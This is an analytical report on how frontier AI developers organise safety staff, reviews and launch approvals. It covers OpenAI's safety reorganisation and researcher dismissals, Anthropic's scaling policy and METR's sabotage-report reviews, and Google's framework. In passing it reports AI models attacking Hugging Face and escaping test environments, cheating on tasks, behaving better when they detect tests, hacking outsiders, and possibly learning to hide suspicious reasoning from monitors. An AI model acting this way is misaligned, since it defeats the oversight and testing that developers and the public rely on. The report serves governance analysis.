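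In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His responsibilities had included aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis.

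The merger was OpenAI's second in less than two years to place safety under a research leader. It was first reported eleven days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, so it was probably not a response to the attack. The timing doesn't show that Heidecke left because of the merger.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the team was closed at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies closing it, and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the reorganisation.

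The change may be smaller than "disband" suggests, because OpenAI had already spread some of this work across several teams. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes an earlier 2025 reshuffle, when a spokesperson said that several teams shared the preparedness work. The preparedness team had also changed leaders often. OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as its head in July 2024 without a public announcement, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, another senior figure in its work, later left the team.

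OpenAI says Jain is now responsible for combining the specialists' findings. Jain reports up through Glaese, who is also responsible for research. This gives the specialists more independence than if each reported to the head of a product, but it would not meet the carmakers' top grade of independence, because the specialists and the researchers share a manager. OpenAI has not said who sets the specialists' pay, or whether they can take a disagreement to the board's committee without going through Glaese.

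### Separate or embedded safety staff

The best reason to place safety specialists inside the teams that build models is that they can act early. A biologist who works with the training team might notice that a new dataset contains instructions for growing dangerous viruses and ask a colleague to remove them before training begins. A separate team might discover the model's resulting ability weeks later, when removing it is difficult and may not fully work. An embedded specialist also hears about informal changes that never appear in a test report.

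Another argument for this arrangement, made by TNW, is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Engineers may also come to see safety as that team's job. The study of banks by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggested that other managers similarly policed themselves less after banks appointed chief risk officers.

But the biologist is in a weaker position if the problem appears just before launch. Objecting might delay a project that colleagues have worked on for months, and the person who decides the biologist's bonus may want to launch. A specialist could also become more lenient without noticing, from hearing the builders' reasons every day. Someone in a separate team, with a different manager, has less to lose by recommending a delay.

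A separate team can also combine evidence from different fields. Suppose cybersecurity specialists find that a model sometimes escapes from its test environment, and specialists in self-improvement find that the same model can write good training code. Each group might consider its own result manageable, but the combination is more worrying. Before the Hugging Face attack, different OpenAI staff saw different signs of trouble and nobody put them together in time. This supports having a team that sees all the evidence, but Preparedness still existed during those months, so having such a team was not enough.

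Months before the attack, two employees also told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, staff had already found the problem, so putting more specialists near the models would not have solved it. The employees needed enough authority to insist on monitoring, or a direct route to someone who had it.

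A developer can combine the two arrangements, since finding a problem and deciding what to do about it are different tasks. Embedded specialists could do most of the testing, while a small separate group reviews their results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could be that separate group, but its leadership rotates on one-year terms. A company spokesperson said in 2025 that rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation could also mean that each leader soon depends again on managers whose launches they may have opposed.

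OpenAI could find out whether embedding safety specialists works better than a separate team by recording when someone first notices a problem, when it reaches a person who can stop the work, and what that person decides. The records would favor embedding if staff fixed more problems before the formal review and serious warnings still reached senior leaders. They would favor a separate team if reviewers kept finding dangers that the embedded specialists had missed or played down, especially those that span several fields. OpenAI could also check whether specialists who recommended delays later received smaller raises than similar colleagues.

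Simply comparing the months before and after July 2026 would be misleading, because OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring at about the same time. Its monitors caught the September escape within minutes, but probably more because of the new detectors than the reporting lines. The number of delays is also hard to interpret, since fewer delays could mean that specialists now fix problems earlier or that they have become less willing to object. Outsiders would need to see some of the warnings to tell which.

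### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

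OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9 it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not disclose what they were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

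Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They also posted separate explanations on social media. OpenAI disputes their version of events, and much of what they describe happened in private.

| Researcher | Grounds, according to the researcher | The researcher's response |
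|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was part of the job, and Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | OpenAI said that Wang had accessed an executive's email | The access was for recruiting, and IT did not act on a request to remove it. After opening a sensitive email by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes |
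| Balesni | Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests | Balesni's outside contacts were part of work that senior colleagues knew about and supported, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Balesni's outside work concerned an agreement between AI companies to keep models monitorable. Developers can currently look for signs of bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem. Some new designs could make this harder, and a company that gives them up alone might fall behind its competitors. Such an agreement is difficult to negotiate without discussing at least some technical details with people at other organisations.

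On September 1, The Information had published an article about a supposedly less monitorable technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three denied being its source and said the article had undermined their efforts to reach an agreement. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and wrote that OpenAI had never raised this allegation with them.

Later reports gave a more specific reason for the dismissals. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential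 information outside the company.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Someone leaking secrets would have a reason to use them, but so would a careful person worried about a stolen phone. They also make it harder for an innocent employee to prove what the conversations were about. OpenAI had itself given Redwood and METR information about the Hugging Face incident, so contact with people at either organization was not necessarily suspicious. What the researchers shared and whether they had permission would matter more.

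The evidence on METR's role is similarly incomplete. Korbak's account is a first-hand report of a conversation, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Even if it is accurate, "the way I communicated" could refer to a real breach of confidentiality or to frankness that embarrassed the company. A September 9 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and limited the data to one week of the agents' activity. An employee helping auditors under such limits could easily tell them something they needed to know and the company wanted to withhold, though no public evidence shows that this happened.

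On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until November 13 to answer. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but that is part of the dispute, because the researchers describe their outside contacts as ordinary work, not as an attempt to expose wrongdoing.

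### What protects an employee who disagrees?

OpenAI has good reasons to enforce confidentiality. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company that could not punish leaks would probably give its safety staff much less access to models and documents. But staff with extensive access are easier to accuse, because they handle more secrets and have more chances to make a mistake. Wang's explanation, if true, shows how access that an employee no longer wanted could become grounds for dismissal.

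OpenAI described its policies as clear, while the researchers wrote that the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". Both could be right, because a general rule against disclosing secrets can be clear and still leave an employee unsure which facts an invited auditor may learn. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written list of permitted topics, and a named person to approve anything not on it, would protect honest employees and make a real violation easier to prove.

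An independent reviewer could check much of the disputed account without publishing secrets. The reviewer could look for Wang's request to the IT department, ask Balesni's managers what they had approved, and compare Korbak's messages with the policy in force when he sent them. The board's committee would be a natural choice, provided it could obtain the evidence directly instead of relying on a summary from the managers who made the decision.

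Bank rules offer limited help here because they protect the heads of risk and audit, not their staff. A board could not sensibly approve each dismissal of a safety researcher, but it could require written reasons, approval from someone outside the research organisation, and a right of appeal to the committee. OpenAI could still dismiss someone who had leaked its secrets. These steps need not take long, and the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

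Pay has been another source of pressure at OpenAI. Until 2024, its exit agreements let the company take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised it publicly. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company promised to change its paperwork. The provision could still keep people quiet without being enforced, and some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that they had filed a complaint about restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

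Current and former employees had asked for broader protection that June. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they wanted AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half signed anonymously. Companies can object that an employee could be wrong about the danger and still reveal valuable secrets. Requiring that other channels fail first partly answers this objection, but it also requires channels that staff trust. California's whistleblower law does not cover routine conversations with an outside auditor, so it does not settle the question of protection for people like Korbak.

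Earlier dismissals also left outsiders unable to tell whether OpenAI had punished dissent. In 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously worked on safety, for alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In early 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. These cases do not establish a pattern of retaliation, because the facts of each are different and disputed. But remaining staff must judge the risk of speaking up from the same incomplete information, and they may become cautious even if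 every dismissal was justified.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and some employees do still speak up in groups. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing frontier development. But signing a petition with hundreds of others is much safer than being the only person in a meeting to oppose a model's launch. OpenAI could run an anonymous survey, like Boeing's in 2016, asking safety staff whether they feel free to object, and send the results to the board's committee and managers at the same time.

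## Anthropic: the scaling officer, internal reviewers and the trust

Anthropic has published criticism of its own safety assessments, both from METR and from employees who did not write the assessments. Outsiders can therefore read the kind of disagreement that OpenAI has mostly kept private. But Anthropic's policy lets two of its own people approve an ordinary launch. The reviewers also agreed with the company's main conclusion in both sabotage reports they examined, so nobody knows what would happen if they rejected it.

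### Who approves a launch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the company's rules for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on December 2. The policy puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, decides how to interpret the policy in unclear cases, checks major contracts against it and makes sure the work has enough resources.

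Much of the process centres on risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The company's specialists draft a report, and colleagues look for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The chief executive and the scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They approve the report before sending it, with their decision and the colleagues' criticisms, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

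The two executives' approval of a report isn't enough in one situation. Anthropic might argue that launching a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would add little danger, because a rival already sells one that is just as helpful. If this kind of argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the trust must also approve the report. A stronger check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument tempting. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", and the people drafting the report have the first opportunity to present it as a minor one.

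| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling officer | Risk assessments, colleagues' criticisms, reports of breaches | Approve launches and, with the chief executive, risk reports |
| Internal reviewers | The draft report, including text the public cannot see | Criticise it in writing |
| Board | Approved reports, the criticisms, quarterly updates on breaches | Approve changes to the policy, and reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals |
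| Trust | Approved reports, the criticisms, regular briefings | Approve the same kind of report, request an outside review, accept or refuse the proposed reviewers |
| Outside reviewers | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Publish their criticisms |

The scaling officer seems to have more than a right to advise, since launches need the officer's approval. But the policy has no rule on who can appoint or dismiss the officer or set the officer's pay. Under the Basel principles, a bank's board or its risk committee would approve all three decisions. The policy also has no rule for a deadlock between the officer and the chief executive. If the officer opposed a launch and then gave way, the board might never learn of the objection unless someone had included it in the written feedback.

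Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the scaling officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. In early 2026 it also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). This is probably useful, because an employee who is unsure about a rule may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

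The policy also bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees must receive each risk report without redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic said that a growing company needed to restrict its most sensitive information. Staff with regular clearance who no longer receive the full report still get a version with few redactions.

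### The end of the unilateral pause

Earlier versions of the policy contained a stronger promise. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. However, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company use interim measures if it could not meet the full standard immediately, provided those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

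Version 3.0 ended the unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't. It justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

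The argument is fairly strong for a pause of a year and much weaker for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and the following month it could not meet demand for its new model. A developer with a small lead could lose it in a long pause, but most of the safety problems described so far needed days or weeks of work.

Anthropic's remaining conditional promises apply only to models it calls "highly capable". The company will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. To judge these conditions, Anthropic needs to know about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, and it concedes that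 it will often lack that knowledge. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

The old commitment helped safety teams mainly by putting the burden of argument on the company. A researcher who found the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule and ask why the company was not following it. Under the current policy, the same researcher has to persuade the chief executive and the scaling officer that the benefits of stopping outweigh the drawbacks. In exchange, the company must explain publicly why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, which earlier versions did not require in this form.

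The definition of "highly capable" determines when the remaining promises apply and helps determine when an outside review is compulsory. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not qualify on the second ground if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress had slowed.

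Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to put into words. That is believable, since the earlier wording was ambiguous. But Anthropic had already said in February that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an older, lower threshold for AI research. JPMorgan's experience in 2012 is a reason for caution when a company redefines a limit it is approaching. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by reporting, for a year or so, whether its models would have crossed the previous version of the threshold.

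### What reviewers changed in the pilot report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic tried out internal and external review on a report about Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging code or training data. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

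Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote the internal review. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author said the team had access to all the same information as the authors. Ziegler and Hubinger endorsed the overall assessment of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. This arrangement satisfies the basic rule that nobody should check their own work. It is less clear whether the team would meet the carmakers' top grade, which also requires separate management and resources.

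METR reviewed the report at the same time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the company shared:

- the full text of the report and a draft of the internal review
- sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour
- the internal evidence behind the decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy
- written and spoken answers to METR's questions

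METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company knew of no hidden abilities and had not trained the model to conceal any. It then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR managed to interview only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is good because it doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever answered for the company.

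The main disagreement was about the reasoning a model writes down while it works. Anthropic's report argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff who read that reasoning would probably notice a plot. METR replied that concealing a bad motive might not be a complex task. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out without planning to deceive anyone.

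Anthropic had told METR that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the clearest case in which an outside reviewer changed a factual premise of an AI company's safety argument. An internal team that relies on information from the people who wrote the report can easily repeat their mistakes.

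An earlier draft of METR's review had 23 objections, six of them significant. The published version had 12, three of them significant, although some of those were new. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Bowman and colleagues wrote that working with both teams had led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and had supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models to reason.

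No launch depended on the result. Anthropic described the report as a pilot that its policy did not yet require, and Opus 4 had been on sale for months when the reviews appeared in October. Accepting an objection is much easier under those conditions than in the week before a release.

### The Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026, having promised in advance to write one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR began its formal review the following day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it marked as "uncertain" one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests.

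METR worried that Opus 4.6 could distinguish artificial tests from real work and behave better in the tests. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. METR warned that it had not used the same methods to detect cheating in both models, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

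The other major objection was to how Anthropic had decided that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could be made to do this within three months, but five had originally answered that it was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a badly worded question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could also have put pressure on them. Anthropic does not seem to have followed up with anyone whose original answer supported its conclusion.

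The survey is a small example of why independence matters even when no one intends to mislead. These employees used the model every day, so they had excellent access. Their first answers were probably closer to what an anonymous survey would have found. A company that wants its staff's honest opinion should have someone outside the project conduct any follow-up and publish the original answers alongside the revised ones.

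Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and revised the report after reading METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. Some of the company's private answers were unflattering. For example, it told METR that one of its experiments on secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, instead of about 10%.

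METR acknowledged that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Whoever approved the launch did not have that evidence, so METR's agreement in March does not mean it would have approved the model in early February on what Anthropic knew then.

Anthropic could also block publication of METR's entire review, because the process was still a pilot. It did not do so, and METR published on March 12. Anthropic's only edit led METR to rephrase one minor point that would have revealed too much about how the company trains its models. But a reviewer who knows that a client can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR wants future pre-publication checks to cover only confidential details.

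Under the current policy, reviewers in a formal external review must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, a condition Anthropic's own staff could hardly meet. However, Anthropic promises reviewers only the report and some answers to their questions, not the underlying records. By contrast, an assessor under the functional safety standard has a right to all relevant information. METR obtained much more than the report, but did so by asking for it.

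Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report on a highly capable model is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge the risk themselves. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, by which time the chief executive and scaling officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. In May, METR published another review, which examined the company's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk by automating research.

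### Before employees use a model

Anthropic's best-documented safety review before internal deployment took place during a 24-hour hold on Claude Mythos Preview. The review cleared the model for staff use but missed its most worrying behaviour. Anthropic's scaling policy does not require such a hold. It requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Anthropic's next risk report must then discuss how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Both requirements can take effect after staff have started using the model. As written, OpenAI's November 2026 rules are stronger because they require a review before staff use, but they leave unclear who must conduct it.

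*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a related complaint that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made in October 2026. Calvin objected that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote alongside its scaling policy, contained nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended both that framework and the February changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want when testing methods change every few months, but the company would still be free to choose its tests under a rule that required it to finish some review before staff use a model.

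### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock-market listing ever. Delaying a model can now affect the company's share price the same day.

The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker's report on the prospectus, so outside investors who want faster launches cannot outvote them. This protects the company's safety commitments only as long as the founders believe in them. Amodei is both a founder and the chief executive, so part of this majority belongs to the management that the safety function is supposed to check.

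The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main counterweight. It has places for five trustees and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes control the other three seats. The trust chooses its own new members. According to Anthropic, it recently appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

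The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that the decision go to the board. The scaling policy requires approval from anyone outside management only where comparisons with rivals play a major role. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety standards.

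The trust could still stop a launch indirectly. It would have to learn about the problem, persuade the directors it appointed (or replace them), and have the board overrule the chief executive. This might work against a long-term decline in safety, but it is a slow way to stop a launch that is days away. The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 also suggest that trustees would hesitate to take such a drastic step over a single release.

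In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust two powers that were smaller but much easier to use. The trust could request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review by the time of the August risk report, and thought it should request one for the next. The trustees may have been satisfied with what they read. But requesting a review takes little effort, and if they did it routinely, no particular request would look like an accusation.

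### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before the listing. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

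More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They may distrust Anthropic for different reasons, and some of them founded other AI companies, so the number of signatures is better evidence of the company's reputation than of how its safety staff work.

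The charge most relevant to those staff is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them by dropping its promise to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend because the company published the new policy, its reasons and a list of changes.

Amodei had already answered similar criticisms in the October reply to Calvin, arguing that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" by showing others how to build AI responsibly. As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, Amodei cited its support for California's law on frontier AI, its strict biological safeguards and its delay of Mythos. Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The three examples of sacrifice are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders sometimes put safety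 ahead of revenue. But the leaders wanted to make those decisions, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could have forced them to.

### Published dissent without a veto

The main advantage of Anthropic's arrangement is that people outside the company can check the reasoning. Anyone can read METR's objections and decide whether the report answers them. Publication also gives internal reviewers some protection, because a company would find it awkward to punish people for criticism it had commissioned and published. OpenAI's committee has more power, but the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a secret veto was very effective or almost unused.

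Publishing the reviews works only if someone responds to them. In both sabotage reviews, the objections improved the evidence and the wording but did not change the conclusion. That is appropriate if the conclusion was right, as METR thought it was. The arrangement has not been tested in the harder case where the reviewers believe a model is too dangerous to release, the chief executive disagrees, and a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic's policy would then require the company to send the reviewers' criticisms to the board and the trust, but not to wait for an answer.

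A short waiting period would fix part of this. If the scaling officer or the internal reviewers objected to a launch in writing, the company could send the objection to the trust and delay the launch, perhaps for a week. The trust could then ask for an outside review or urge the directors to intervene before the launch. Most launches would presumably draw no such objection and so would not be delayed. Anthropic has also pledged to admit outside assessors, who could tell the trust about a dispute that managers had left out of their briefing.

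## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI: review councils and their limits

Outsiders know which two people approve Anthropic's risk reports and that OpenAI's chief executive decides on its launches. They know less about who decides at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google has a forum that approves model releases, but its safety framework leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Microsoft shared a review board with OpenAI but later tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. For Meta and xAI, much of the evidence comes from an outside index that graded both poorly on governance.

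### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. A model would reach one, for example, if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Version 3.1, published on April 17, added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers.

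Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each critical level. If it reaches an alert threshold, they analyse the risk, with help from outside experts if necessary. If it reaches a critical level, they also write a safety case. The company can release the model only if the "appropriate governance function" then judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Suppose a new Gemini model could help people carry out very damaging cyberattacks. The team adds filters and account checks, tries to get past them, and explains in a safety case why few criminals would succeed. If another company already sells a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google's reviewers can also count that in favour of release. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on this kind of argument, but Google describes no stricter approval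 for such cases.

The framework is weaker on models that stay inside the company. For abilities that people could misuse, such as hacking, Google requires approval of the safeguards only before external release. Internal use needs approval only if it is high-risk and the model has reached one of the levels for automating AI research or for misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Further development does not need this approval. OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether Google would treat such a test as high-risk internal use or as further development. One of Google's tracked levels covers models that can get around basic oversight, so the framework might apply to a similar model.

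Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers governance in a single paragraph, where the company calls its internal structure "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. It names no officer or council and gives no procedure for a safety researcher who thinks the governance function has made a mistake. In an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk considered the update an improvement overall but called the governance section thin.

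### Google's review councils

Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) supplies some of the missing names. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and products that use the models go through separate reviews. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements these reviews. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people.)

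The forum is presumably the "appropriate governance function" for most releases, though the framework does not identify it as such. Google's description does not specify who sits on the forum, whether its members vote, or whether it has ever refused a release. The council could warn Alphabet's directors, but they would hear the warning alongside the managers whose plans they might need to question. It is also unclear whether the council can overrule the forum.

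The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has independent experts grade AI companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The studies of banks suggest that such an officer's status and access to the board would matter more than the title.

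An earlier Google council, the Advanced Technology Review Council, came under pressure from senior executives after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. At a meeting with research and safety executives on the council, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, said that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI, according to an account in Communications Today. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group and attended the meeting, later told the group's staff that Walker's message was "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," according to a recording that The New York Times reviewed.

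Walker asked for objections, and a company can reasonably tell its reviewers that a project is urgent. But executives who have just heard what the chief executive wants will probably raise only the concerns that staff can fix on schedule. The same article describes a researcher, El Mhamdi, who refused to make substantial changes that Google's reviewers wanted in a paper. He released it through a French university and resigned, partly over what he called "research censorship". Both episodes happened before the first version of the framework came out in May 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the current bodies behave.

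### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft bases some of its checks on how people will use an AI system. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of uses that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Those uses then go through additional governance steps. This approach suits a system that screens job applicants, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

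Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board for the most capable models. In a 2023 description of its safety practices, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed them needed a review before it was first released or used in other products. Microsoft said the companies had followed this process for several models, including GPT-4.

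### The India test

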